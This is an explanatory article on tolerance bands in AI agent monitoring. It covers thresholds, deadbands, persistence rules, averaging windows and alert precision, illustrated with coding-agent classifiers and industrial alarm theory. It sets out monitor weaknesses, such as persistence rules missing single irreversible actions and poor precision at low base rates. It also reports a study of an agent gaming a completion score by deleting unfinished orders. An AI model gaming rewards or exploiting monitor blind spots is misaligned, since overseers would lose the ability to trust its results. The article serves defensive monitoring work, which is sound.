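# Tolerance bands in AI guardrails and monitoring: false alarms, operator attention and gradual drift

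## Guardrails, monitors and operators: the basic terms

A tolerance band is the range of values within which a monitoring system raises no alert and takes no action. On a bedside heart monitor, for example, a nurse sets a lower and an upper limit for the patient's pulse, and the alarm sounds only when the pulse leaves that range. Organisations now monitor AI systems in much the same way. Software scores what the AI system writes or does, and sends no alert while the score stays inside the band. Hospitals and control rooms have long had to decide how wide to make the band. The same question now arises for AI because AI systems have begun to run commands and move data on their own, taking far more actions than staff could check themselves.

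A *monitor* is a process that scores an AI system's behaviour and can raise an alert. A *guardrail* is a check that can block, alter or pause an AI system's input, output or action. Many products do both. A monitor with no guardrail attached can only report, so the action goes ahead and someone may learn of it afterwards.

The *operator* is the person who must respond to alerts or approval requests. Few operators spend all day monitoring. A programmer whose AI assistant asks for permission to run a command is usually writing something else, and a security analyst has other incidents open. This other work is the operator's *concurrent task*, and it causes much of the trouble with tolerance bands.

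### From a score to a decision

A monitor can score a single action (a command, just before it runs), an output (a reply, before the reader gets it) or a whole session (hours of work, usually after it ends). The score may be a probability that the action is harmful, a count of errors, or a yes or no. A *threshold*, the edge of the tolerance band, turns the score into a decision. With a threshold of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, a command that scores 0.79 passes silently and one that scores 0.81 triggers a response. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 makes the band *narrow*, so small deviations trigger a response. Raising it to 0.95 makes the band *wide*. Moving the threshold doesn't change how the AI system behaves or how well the monitor tells good commands from bad.

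When an action crosses the threshold, the monitoring system either blocks it automatically or calls a person. An automatic block takes seconds and needs nobody's attention, and a mistaken one wastes a step or, at worst, leaves a legitimate job undone. A person is slower and has to interrupt other work, but may know things the monitor isn't given, such as whether a colleague still needs the files. Checking before the action makes the AI system wait for an answer, but checking afterwards means the operator can only repair the damage.

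### One command, step by step

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. A coding agent is a language model that writes software and runs commands on a developer's machine. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes Claude Code's current rules. In Manual mode, the developer has to approve most file edits, commands and network requests before they happen. Auto mode gives this job to a second model, called the classifier. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several paid plans in August 2026 (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

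Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adapts a case from the company's incident log. A developer types "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel lines of work on the same code, stored either locally on the developer's machine or remotely on a server that colleagues share. The agent lists the remote branches, builds a search pattern that matches some of them, and proposes a command to delete every match.

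The system first checks whether the developer has written a rule that allows or forbids this kind of command. If so, the system follows that rule, with some exceptions. Most read-only actions and edits inside the project folder run without review, so the listing runs at once. The deletion is neither, so it goes to the classifier.

The classifier receives the developer's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic strips out the agent's own explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to allow a command. On a first, fast pass, the classifier gives a single yes or no, under an instruction to "err on the side of blocking". This narrow band stops many harmless commands. Flagged commands go through a second pass with the same input but a different closing instruction, which asks for careful reasoning. This amounts to a wider band, and most of the harmless commands get through.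 The branch deletion fails both passes because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the developer may have meant only the local branches.

The threshold in this chain is set by the wording of an instruction rather than by a visible number. Telling the classifier to "err on the side of blocking" has the same effect as a lower cut-off on a numerical score. An engineer therefore cannot look up the width of the tolerance band in a settings file, and can only learn it by running many commands through the classifier and counting how many pass.

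The deletion does not run. The agent gets the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer path, and the developer gets a notification but no approval request. Suppose the agent then proposes two variants of the same deletion and the classifier blocks both. That makes three blocks in a row, which pauses auto mode and brings up an approval request on the developer's screen. Twenty blocks in a session have the same effect. If the developer approves, auto mode resumes. The count is a second tolerance band, applied to the classifier's verdicts. One or two blocks in a row fall inside it and trigger no approval request. Engineers call a requirement of several consecutive readings a persistence rule. In a run with no person attached, there is normally nobody to ask, so the action stays blocked and the agent continues with the rest of its work. If the classifier returns no usable verdict,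 Claude Code denies the action, treating the monitor's failure as a reading outside the band.

Other products follow a similar plan. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, sells a monitor for coding agents, which it describes in *Announcing Watcher Live*. Fixed rules approve or deny 55% of the actions in the company's internal traffic. A cheap language model refers about 6% of all actions to a stronger model, which makes the final decision on them. These are the vendor's own figures at its default settings, and another company's traffic could divide quite differently.

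### Single events and daily averages

The chain above judges one command at a time. A team might also keep a dashboard that plots the daily average risk score of all the same agent's commands. The chain and the dashboard need different bands, and a made-up example shows how much the bands differ.

Suppose the agent issues 10,000 commands a day, each scored from 0 to 100, with an average score of 12, and the guardrail blocks anything above 80. One day the agent proposes to delete a customer database. The command scores 95, so the guardrail blocks it. On the dashboard, that command raises the daily average by (95 − 12)/10,000, or about 0.008 points, which is too little to see on a chart.

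Now suppose that no single command scores unusually high, but the typical score rises by 0.1 points a day. After fifty days the average is 17. A command that would once have scored 20 now scores 25, which is still far below 80, so the guardrail has had almost nothing to react to. A dashboard with a band from 11 to 13 would have alerted after about ten days.

A band of one point either side would be useless for single commands, whose scores might easily have a standard deviation of 15 points. If the 10,000 scores are independent, though, their average has a standard deviation of 15/√10,000, or 0.15 points, and the same band is more than wide enough. Real commands are not independent, because those from one session resemble each other, so a real average would vary more and need a wider band than this calculation suggests. That band would still be far narrower than the one for a single command.

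The creeping rise in this example is *drift*, a slow, sustained change in behaviour or reliability whose individual steps are too small to trigger an alert. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US standards institute NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) use "monitoring" for any kind of measurement of an AI system in working use, which includes both the dashboard and the guardrail. They list tracking drift as one reason to monitor, and say that detecting it is one of the problems practitioners have yet to solve.

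### Four outcomes

When a monitor checks a case, there are four possible outcomes, because the case is either safe or unsafe and the monitor either alerts or does not. A block counts here as an alert.

| | The monitor alerts | The monitor stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **The case is unsafe** | Correct alert | Miss |
| **The case is safe** | False alarm | Correct silence |

In the branch example, the block is a correct alert if the developer wanted to keep the remote branches, but a false alarm if the developer meant to delete them and the pattern matched the right ones. In another example from Anthropic, an agent tries to post a script to a public code-sharing service to get help with an error, and the classifier blocks it because the user may regard the script as confidential. Whether that is a false alarm depends on whether the user does regard it as confidential, which may not be in the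 record. Every error rate therefore depends on somebody's judgement about which cases are "safe" and which are "unsafe".

A monitor's *false-positive rate* is the share of safe cases that set off an alert, and its *false-negative rate* is the share of unsafe cases that do not. *Alert precision*, the chance that a given alert points to an unsafe case, depends on both of these rates and on the *base rate*, the share of monitored cases that are unsafe.

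The base rate is hard to measure. An operator can investigate an alert to find out whether it was a false alarm, but a miss looks the same as a correct silence at the time. Counting alerts does not help much, because the count includes false alarms and leaves out misses. To estimate the base rate, somebody has to review a sample of the cases on which the monitor was silent, and if unsafe cases are rare, the sample has to be very large.

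### What makes the width hard to choose

A narrow band takes up operators' attention because every alert that reaches a person takes time and interrupts what they are doing. Anthropic reports that approval prompts required developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of a project, and that people who face that many requests may come to approve them without reading, which is known as approval fatigue. With automatic blocking, a false alarm interrupts the agent instead of the person. The agent loses a step and tries something else, but repeated blocks still end in a request to the developer.

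Widening the band gives the operator fewer alarms to check but lets more unsafe actions through. The harm depends on what those actions can do. Overwriting a scratch file is a nuisance, but sending a company's passwords to an outside server cannot be undone. A single threshold for both would be too strict for the file or too lax for the passwords.

Drift is a separate problem, because no threshold on single readings detects it well. To catch a rise of 0.1 points a day from individual commands, an engineer would have to narrow the band until ordinary variation set off alarms all day. Comparing current scores with those from last week or last month reveals the change, but a check that scores each command without storing the result can't make that comparison. A team can therefore tune its guardrail to an acceptable balance of false alarms and misses and still not know how the agent's behaviour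 is changing over time.

### The scale of monitoring in 2026

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a statement known as the Singapore Consensus, describe a sharp rise in the deployment of AI agents during 2025 that continued into 2026. They point out that agents, unlike earlier generative models, act directly on the systems they connect to, and they list real-time monitoring and the ability to intervene among their research priorities. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 published tools, found that tools that let an agent change something, rather than read or reason, grew from 27% of tool use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The study is based on downloads, which don't show whether an agent went on to call the tool, so the figures are an indirect measure of what agents do. Even so, a shift of that size means that in many more of the cases a monitor checks,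 a missed problem has direct effects in the world.

The fullest public figures on volume come from AI companies themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* named oversight of agents as one of three things the company would report on. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A monitor checked every action before it ran, making more than a billion decisions over the month, and blocked about one action in 47,000. That is about 21,000 blocks, or nearly 700 a day. If a person spent two minutes reviewing each block, the work would take about 23 hours a day, enough for three full-time reviewers. If the band were narrower and the monitor blocked one action in 470, still only about 0.2%, the company would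 need nearly 300 reviewers working at the same rate.

Anthropic also runs a monitor that checks transcripts after the work is done. It flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. The company says its monitoring is meant to catch both immediate threats and behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents also reviews sessions after they finish. Over five months, SecurityBrief New Zealand reported, it covered tens of millions of sessions, and about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to the company's safety and security teams. Many of those alerts came from staff deliberately provoking bad behaviour.

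People review only a tiny fraction of what agents do, and a threshold determines which actions they see. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) add in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that reviewing is skilled work. When a monitor flags a bank's agent for turning away a new client, the reviewer has to decide whether the agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory, which takes more than practice at sorting alerts.

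More computing does not guarantee a quick answer. In 2026, Anthropic searched 481 million past transcripts for models that had reached the open internet, and its first sweep flagged 9.2 million for closer review. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported that one of the incidents dated from January but the company did not find it until August.

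## Four ways to make a monitor more tolerant

An engineer can reduce false alarms in four ways, all of which are called tolerance: moving the threshold further from normal readings, making an alert slower to clear, requiring several crossings in a row, or averaging the readings before comparing them with the threshold. Each change removes a different kind of false alarm and delays or misses a different kind of real event. Most of the theory comes from factories and hospitals, but the same arithmetic applies to readings from a classifier that scores an agent's commands.

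### Distance to the threshold

Ordinary readings vary, so some of them cross a threshold set close to the normal level. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026), an evaluation of detectors for industrial plants, uses one reading every 30 seconds. A monitor at that rate takes 2,880 readings a day. If normal readings follow a bell curve, a threshold two standard deviations above the mean produces about 66 false crossings a day. A threshold at three standard deviations produces about four a day, and one at four produces about one every eleven days.

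A wider band takes longer to catch a real problem. If an unsafe state raises readings by three standard deviations, they cross the narrowest of these thresholds on 84% of checks, the middle one on 50% and the widest on 16%. The mean waits for a crossing are 1.2, 2 and 6.3 checks. A milder unsafe state that raises readings by one standard deviation would take about 740 checks on average, or six hours, to cross the widest threshold.

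*Computing Detection Delays in Industrial Alarm Systems* (Adnan, Izadi and Chen, 2011) shows that with a plain threshold, the detection delay depends only on how readings behave after a fault begins. An engineer with only normal readings can therefore predict the false alarms but not the delay. Widening the threshold also does little to prevent false alarms on harmless cases with extreme scores, because a threshold wide enough to let them through would let most unsafe cases through as well.

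### The deadband

A *deadband* is the gap between the value that starts an alert and the value that clears it. Suppose a monitor alerts above 80 and the scores run 82, 78, 81, 79, 83, 76, 68. Without a deadband, the operator gets three alerts in seven readings. If the alert clears only below 70, the operator gets one, which lasts until the final reading. Engineers call the repeated alerts chattering. According to the International Society of Automation (ISA), a 1% deadband greatly reduces chattering. So does an off-delay, which keeps an alert open for a few seconds after the reading returns to normal.

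The deadband removes repeats of an alert but not the first one, even if the first one is false. Whether it delays detection depends on how the engineer creates the gap. Adnan and colleagues say that deadbands delay the alarm, while ISA says that they delay only its clearing. Raising the value that starts the alert adds delay, because the signal then has to move further to trigger it. Lowering the value that clears the alert adds none. The average delay even shrinks slightly under Adnan and colleagues' formula, because an earlier false alarm may still be on when the real fault begins, but this is little help if the operator has already dismissed that alarm.

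A standing alert also hides later events, since a second event raises no new alert until the first one clears, so the size of the deadband matters. In a worked question from ISA, a pressure signal has noise of just under 2%. With a deadband of 1%, the alert still chatters. A deadband of 10% spans the whole distance from normal operation to the threshold, so the alert stays on until the pressure drops below its normal level. ISA recommends 2%. OPC Foundation's *Example for On-Delay, Off Delay and ReAlarmTime* describes another setting, used in some industrial systems, which re-raises an alert that has stood too long as if it had just occurred.

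### The persistence rule

A persistence rule, like the one that counts blocks in Claude Code, acts only after several readings in a row are beyond the threshold. The OPC Foundation gives the example of an electric motor, which briefly draws a large current when it starts. The rule lets this spike pass but still catches a sustained overload.

The effect on false alarms is large, and the calculation is short. Let *p* be the chance that one reading crosses the threshold, and let Eₙ be the mean number of checks until *n* crossings come in a row. A run of *n* needs a run of *n* − 1 first, which takes Eₙ₋₁ checks on average, and then one more check. With probability *p* that check completes the run. Otherwise the count returns to zero and the whole wait starts again. So

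Eₙ = Eₙ₋₁ + 1 + (1 − p)Eₙ, or Eₙ = (Eₙ₋₁ + 1)/p.

Starting from E₁ = 1/p, this works out to

Eₙ = (1 − pⁿ) / ((1 − p)pⁿ).

If each check has a 5% chance of a false crossing, a single crossing comes every 20 checks on average. Two in a row take (20 + 1)/0.05, or 420 checks, and three in a row take (420 + 1)/0.05, or 8,420. The same formula gives the average delay before an alarm once the system is unsafe.

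| Crossings required in a row | Mean checks to a false alarm (5% cross) | Mean checks to detect an unsafe state that crosses on 80% of checks | Mean checks to detect an unsafe state that crosses on 30% of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1.25 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 420 | 2.8 | 14 |
| 3 | 8,420 | 4.8 | 51 |
| 4 | 168,420 | 7.2 | 175 |

At one reading every 30 seconds, requiring three in a row changes 144 false alarms a day into one every three days. An obvious unsafe state then takes about two and a half minutes to detect instead of about 40 seconds, which most operators would accept. The last column is less comfortable. A mild unsafe state, which crosses the threshold on only 30% of checks, takes fifteen times as long to detect as before. (Adnan and colleagues count the first check as zero, so by their formula for a plain threshold the 1.25 in the table would be 0.25.)

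An engineer could get the same false-alarm rate by raising the threshold instead. If the readings follow a bell curve, one false crossing per 8,420 checks needs a threshold about 3.7 standard deviations above normal. The unsafe state that crossed the old threshold on 80% of checks would cross this one on only 12%, so the mean wait would be 8.5 checks, compared with 4.8 under the persistence rule. The persistence rule therefore catches a lasting problem sooner, but it cannot catch a problem that lasts a single check, which the higher threshold has a 12% chance of catching. *Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019), a study of monitors that predict whether a business case will end badly, tunes the threshold and the number of consecutive readings together for this reason, treating an ordinary alarm as a persistence rule of one.

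### Readings that resemble each other

All of these figures assume that each reading is independent of the one before. Adnan and colleagues state this assumption, but real readings often violate it.

Suppose 5% of normal readings still cross the threshold, but the crossings come in bursts, so that after one crossing the next reading has an 80% chance of crossing too. A burst then lasts five readings on average, and a new one begins about once every 100 checks. The chance that a burst reaches three readings is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. A rule that requires three crossings in a row now gives a false alarm about every 150 checks instead of every 8,420.

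Coding agents produce bursts like this. If a classifier misjudges a harmless deletion, it will probably misjudge the agent's next attempt at the same deletion, because the developer's request and the files are the same. The three blocks in a row that pause auto mode may therefore be one mistake repeated. Running the same classifier three times on an identical command would add even less information.

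Hospital figures show the same pattern. *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023), a review, reports that a 15-second delay would remove 60% of the false alarms from blood-oxygen monitors. If a monitor took one reading a second and the readings were independent, that delay would remove almost all the false alarms. The remaining 40% must come from false readings that persist, such as those a loose sensor might produce. The review also reports that a five-second delay would have removed 49% of 316,688 alarms from trauma resuscitation. That figure includes both true and false alarms, so it doesn't show how many real warnings the delay would have removed.

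*Output-Only Identification and Spectral Monitoring of Coupled Feedback Networks* (2026) measured false alarms directly instead of multiplying probabilities. Its monitor checks a simulated network for 20 possible new connections over 151 windows of data. Each window holds 250 readings and starts five readings after the previous one starts, so neighbouring windows share 98% of their data. With a threshold that a single normal estimate would cross about 1% of the time, 90% of the runs without any change still raised a false alarm. Raising the threshold and requiring more crossings in a row reduced that to 10%, but the strictest rule then missed 18 of 40 real changes in the 400 steps that followed them, while the loosest rule missed none. To find out how often a persistence rule will raise a false alarm, an engineer should run it over long recordings of normal behaviour, in their original order.

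### The averaging window

A monitor can also average its most recent readings and compare that average with a threshold. The threshold can then be set closer to the normal value, as it was for the dashboard's daily average. The adjustable setting is the length of the period being averaged.

The agent in the dashboard example has scores that average 12 with a standard deviation of 15. If the scores are independent, the average of ten scores has a standard deviation of 4.7, so a threshold three standard deviations above normal is about 26. One command that scores 95 raises the average only to 20, which doesn't trigger an alert. If the typical score jumps to 40 and stays there, the average passes 26 after about six commands. If the typical score rises only to 20, the average settles at 20 and rarely crosses the threshold.

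With a window of 100 commands, the threshold can drop to 16.5. The small rise to 20 now triggers an alert after about 57 commands, but the jump to 40 takes 17 commands instead of six. A long window is therefore good at detecting small, lasting changes but slow to detect large ones. Alerts also take longer to clear, because the bad readings have to leave the window before the average recovers. For slow changes, engineers often prefer cumulative-sum charts, which add deviations up instead of averaging them.

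Averaging and persistence can give different results on the same readings. The persistence rule treats scores of 81 and 100 the same, and one low score resets its count. An average depends on the size of each score, so a single absurd value, such as one from a broken sensor, can push it over the threshold.

### Three limits that people confuse

None of these settings determines what the threshold should represent. It could be a *control limit*, the edge of what a process normally does (commonly three standard deviations either side of its mean), or a *specification limit*, the edge of what is acceptable. According to JMP, a maker of statistical software, control limits come from data, while specification limits come from the customer or the design.

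NIST's *What is Process Capability?* gives an example in which the specification runs from 8 to 20 and the process has a mean of 16 and a standard deviation of 2. The control limits for single readings are therefore 10 and 22, so a reading of 21 is normal for this process but unacceptable. The process is stable but not good enough, because about 2.3% of its readings exceed 20 if they follow a bell curve. A monitor built on control limits would raise no alarm for most of them. A reading of 9 is outside the control limits but inside the specification, so it is unusual but safe, though someone may want to know why it happened.

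The problem is that the mean is off center, not that the readings vary too much. If the mean were 14, halfway between the specification limits, only 0.27% of readings would fall outside them. To measure this, NIST divides the distance from the mean to the nearer specification limit by three standard deviations. Here the ratio is (20 − 16)/6, or 0.67, and NIST would like it to be at least 1.

The same two problems can arise with AI systems. If an agent exposes a password in 2% of its sessions every month, its behavior is stable but still harmful. A sudden jump to ten times the usual number of files read may be harmless, because the agent could be carrying out an audit that its developer requested.

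Averaging makes it easier to confuse control limits with specification limits. JMP notes that control limits usually apply to summary figures and specification limits to individual measurements. In NIST's example, averages of four readings would have control limits of 13 and 19, well inside the specification, even though one individual reading in 44 falls outside it.

A *statistical tolerance interval* is a range, estimated from a sample, that holds at least a stated share of all cases with a stated confidence. Suppose a team scores 299 safe sessions and sets the threshold at the highest score. The chance that all 299 would fall within the lowest 99% of safe scores is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. The team can therefore be 95% confident that at most 1% of future safe sessions will cross the threshold, provided the sessions are independent and future ones come from the same kind of work. With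 100 sessions, the confidence would be only 63%. The interval is based only on safe sessions, so it gives no assurance that unsafe ones will score higher.

Some governance papers use "tolerance band" in another sense. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) recommend tolerance bands for false positives and false negatives, meaning permitted rates of monitoring error. The distinction matters because an engineer can leave the band on a risk score at 80 while a change in the agent's work doubles the false-positive rate. A permitted rate also doesn't set the number of interruptions, which depends on how many decisions the detector makes. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* points out that a rate of 0.1% produces about three false alarms in a day of 2,880 decisions, and fewer if the detector decides less often.

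### A telecom network run by agents

*From Intents to Actions* (Demirel, Soldati and Wang, 2026) describes an experimental mobile network, built and tested in simulation at Ericsson, that combines all four settings. A person states a goal, such as giving streaming users at least 7 megabits per second whenever possible. A language model turns the goal into numerical limits, and other software adjusts the radio settings to meet them.

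The monitor groups its measurements into intervals of, for example, ten seconds and keeps a fixed number of recent intervals. It calculates the share that break the limit, which the paper calls the violation ratio. An alert starts when this ratio rises above one value and ends only when it falls below a lower one. The gap between the two values is a deadband, and engineers call the resulting behaviour hysteresis.

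As an invented example, suppose the monitor keeps the last ten 10-second intervals, starts an alert when more than half are bad, and ends it when fewer than a fifth are. A sudden, complete failure then starts an alert after six bad intervals, or one minute. Once a long failure ends, the alert takes nine good intervals, or a minute and a half, to clear. The ratio works like a relaxed persistence rule, because one good interval during a failure doesn't reset the count.

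The alert goes to a second language model, which recommends only a direction: raise the limit, lower it or leave it alone. Ordinary code calculates the size of the change and enforces a maximum step, a maximum number of changes per alert, a waiting time between changes, and a minimum and maximum for the limit itself. In the paper's worked example, 60% of the intervals fell short of 7 megabits per second, and the average was 6.92. The model recommended lowering the limit, and the code moved it from 7.00 to 6.92.

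The new limit is the average that the network was already delivering, so a limit that once specified what users should get now describes what the network does. Lowering the target is sensible because chasing an impossible one wastes radio capacity on users with poor reception, and total throughput rose by 4.79% after the adjustments began. But if an alert ends after such a change, the reason may be the lower standard and not better service. A cap on each step doesn't prevent a long series of small steps, so the floor is the most important guardrail here.

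Demirel and colleagues also use "deadband" for a small shortfall that the code ignores when it calculates a change. This meaning is unrelated to when an alert starts or clears, so comparing two systems' deadbands requires knowing which meaning applies to each.

### Hard cases

A risk score has no harmful low end, so its band needs only an upper specification limit. NIST allows for one-sided specifications and measures only the distance from the mean to that limit. A lower control limit can still be useful for catching faults in the monitor. If an agent's average risk score falls from 12 to 1 overnight, the classifier may have stopped receiving part of its input, since the agent is unlikely to have become that much safer so quickly.

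Scores from language models raise a different difficulty because they are often uncalibrated. If the scores were calibrated, 80% of the commands scored 0.8 would be unsafe, but the true share might be 10% or 95%. A threshold can still separate higher scores from lower ones, but a cut-off of 0.01 cannot be relied on to meet a specification such as "no more than a 1% chance of harm". Averages are also less reliable, because the step from 0.1 to 0.2 may not represent the same change in risk as the step from 0.8 to 0.9. A persistence rule is less affected because it uses only whether each score crosses the threshold.

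Such scores may also be coarse. If the model answers only in tenths, moving the threshold from 0.81 to 0.89 changes nothing, and moving it past 0.9 may release a large group of cases at once. The false-positive rates of the detectors in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* move in similar jumps. The paper therefore reports detection at the last available threshold that stays within the permitted rate.

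The persistence rule cannot stop a single irreversible action. The monitors in *Fire Now, Fire Later* can wait for several events because the business case is still running and the bad outcome hasn't happened yet. A command to delete a customer database gives the monitor only one reading. If an alarm requires three high scores in a row, the deletion goes through however high it scores. A ten-command average hardly moves after one high score, and a deadband doesn't help because it only affects when an alarm clears.

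For deletions, only the distance to the threshold helps, and only if a guardrail checks the command before it runs. The guardrail can hold the command while another model or the developer reviews it, which gives some of the benefit of a second reading. The threshold has to be close to normal behavior, so the developer will get some false alarms.

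## How band width and rare events decide what an alert is worth

How much an operator should trust an alert depends on where the threshold is set, how well the monitor separates safe cases from unsafe ones, and how rare the unsafe cases are.

### Overlapping scores

When a team scores many safe and unsafe sessions, the two sets of scores overlap. Some safe sessions look alarming, such as one where a developer really did want a whole folder deleted, and some unsafe ones look routine. Any threshold therefore puts some sessions on the wrong side.

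Signal detection theory, a standard tool in research on perception, describes this situation with two numbers. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the mean safe score and the mean unsafe score, measured in standard deviations. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those means. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, gives the formulas for the simplest case, in which both sets follow bell curves of equal spread:

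d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here H is the detection rate, the share of unsafe cases that raise an alert, and F is the false-positive (or false-alarm) rate. The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

If safe scores have a mean of 30, unsafe scores have a mean of 50, and both have a standard deviation of 10, then d′ is 2. A threshold of 40 catches 84% of unsafe sessions and raises a false alarm on 16% of safe ones. Lowering it to 30 catches 98% of unsafe sessions but raises a false alarm on half of the safe ones. Raising it to 50 cuts false alarms to 2.3% but misses half of the unsafe sessions. Changing the threshold only selects a different point on a fixed curve, so reducing one error always increases the other.

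A better monitor has a different curve. If an improved classifier gave unsafe sessions a mean score of 60, d′ would be 3. A threshold of 45 would then catch 93% of unsafe sessions and raise false alarms on 7% of safe ones, cutting both error rates by more than half.

Plotting H against F for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. It is 0.5 for guessing, 0.92 for a d′ of 2 and 1 for perfect separation. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) points out that AUROC needs no assumption about the shape of the distributions, which is useful here because unsafe sessions may well vary more than safe ones.

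When a monitor performs badly, an engineer needs to know whether d′ or c is the cause. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) separates the two for AI overseers that read a long account of another system's work. A persuasive account might make errors harder for the overseer to spot, which would lower d′, or the account might make the overseer more likely to flag any work, good or bad, which would shift c. A new threshold can correct excessive flagging but cannot restore a lost ability to tell good work from bad.

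### A new prompt or a new model

*Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026), a study of reward hacking, shows the difference between moving along a curve and changing it. A reward-hacking agent raises its measured score without doing the work. An honest agent's mistakes can also inflate its score, so a monitor that treats every inflated score as cheating will overwhelm its operator with false alarms.

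In the experiment, a small language model had to reconcile delivery orders while seeing a completion score that it could game, for example by removing unfinished orders from its list. Kezendirane labelled each of 60 episodes by replaying the recorded actions. Fourteen contained an attempt at gaming, 35 were honest failures, nine were honest successes, and the study excluded the other two. Several monitors then judged the same records with the cut-off fixed at 0.5. One prompt gave the monitor a checklist of forbidden actions, and the other had it judge separately whether the agent had completed the task and whether it had manipulated the score.

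| Monitor | Attempts caught, of 14 | Honest failures flagged, of 35 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, two questions | 4 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Llama 8B, checklist | 13 | 20 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, two questions | 9 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, checklist | 6 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Two fixed rules, no language model | 14 | 1 | 0.98 |

(The AUROC column compares gaming attempts only with the 29 honest failures whose scores were inflated.)

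Changing the prompt took the small Llama monitor from flagging almost nothing to flagging more than half of the honest failures. Gemini, which was far better at the task, had fewer false alarms and fewer misses than any plausible compromise between the two Llama results. Kezendirane doesn't claim that capability alone explains the difference, since the two models also differ in size, architecture and training data.

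The fixed rules did best because they encoded the two known tricks. They caught nothing on a trick that no rule or prompt named. Gemini also caught none of 25 new examples, although its explanations usually described what the agent had done. The small Llama monitor, shown the full log, flagged all 25 and none of 25 honest look-alikes, but the reasons it gave were false every time. A monitor therefore has a different d′ for each kind of unsafe behaviour, and a published figure covers only the kinds tested.

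### From error rates to alert precision

Let N be the number of sessions and π the base rate. The monitor raises NπH correct alerts and N(1 − π)F false ones, so the share of alerts that are real is

alert precision = πH / [πH + (1 − π)F].

In a made-up example, a company's agents run 10,000 sessions a day, of which 10 are unsafe. A narrow band detects 97% of unsafe sessions with a 5% false-alarm rate, a middle band detects 90% with a 1% rate, and a wide band detects 70% with a 0.1% rate.

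| Band | Unsafe sessions caught per day | False alarms per day | All alerts per day | Alert precision | Unsafe sessions missed in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 9.7 | 500 | 509 | 1.9% | 9 |
| Middle | 9 | 100 | 109 | 8% | 30 |
| Wide | 7 | 10 | 17 | 41% | 90 |

A 1% false-alarm rate sounds strict, and yet 11 of every 12 alerts from the middle band are false. There are 999 safe sessions for every unsafe one, so 1% of the safe sessions is about as many as all the unsafe sessions put together, ten times over. Dividing real alerts by false ones makes the dependence plainer:

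real alerts : false alerts = [π / (1 − π)] × [H / F].

For the middle band, this is (1/999) × 90, or one real alert for every 11 false ones. Halving the false-alarm rate would raise precision from 8.3% to 15%, while raising detection from 90% to 100% would raise it only to 9.1%.

The averages in the table understate how many false alarms the final narrowing adds for each extra unsafe session caught. Moving from the wide band to the middle one catches two more unsafe sessions a day and adds 90 false alarms, or 45 for each extra catch. Moving from the middle band to the narrow one catches another 0.7 sessions a day and adds 400 false alarms, or about 570 for each extra catch.

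All three bands belong to a single, very good monitor, with a d′ between 3.5 and 3.6, equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.99. Most published detectors do worse, and the way researchers test them hides how much worse they would do on real traffic.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviews eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or anomalous agent behaviour. A hijacked agent follows instructions that an attacker has planted in something it reads, such as an email. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. The paper also tests its own detectors at lower attack rates. One with an AUROC of 0.879 had a precision of 7.6% when 2% of sessions were attacks, or about 12 false alerts for each true one. Its ratio of H to F is about four. At the same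 threshold, its precision would be about 80% on a test set made up half of attacks, and 0.4% at the base rate of the 10,000-session example.

AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that asks a language model whether each action serves the user's goal, ranked sessions better, with an AUROC of 0.93. But when it runs on an open model and uses its own decision rule, only 9.6% of its alerts would be correct at a 2% attack rate.

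In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026), between 39% and 58% of the alarms from mainstream agent-safety monitors fell on safe sessions. The paper calls this a high false-positive rate, but it is the share of alarms that were false, which equals one minus the precision and depends on the share of unsafe sessions in the test data. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) observes that benchmarks set the share of unsafe sessions far above any rate found in deployment. It recommends setting the threshold using only scores on harmless traffic, because deployers have plenty of it and the resulting false-alarm rate does not depend on how rare misuse is.

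*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) reports both error rates, which makes its results easier to apply to other settings. A language model that audited agent records detected 81.5% of unsafe ones and raised a false alarm on 11.8% of safe ones. When tuned rules selected which actions the model audited, these rates fell to 72.8% and 5.9%. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal spread, d′ would be about 2.1 without the rules and 2.2 with them. The rules therefore acted mostly like a wider band, reducing both detections and false alarms, though they also cut the number of audits by 70%. In the 10,000-session example, the full audit would raise nearly 1,200 alerts a day, about eight of them real, and the version with rules would raise about 600, about seven of them real.

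### Rates that a small test cannot settle

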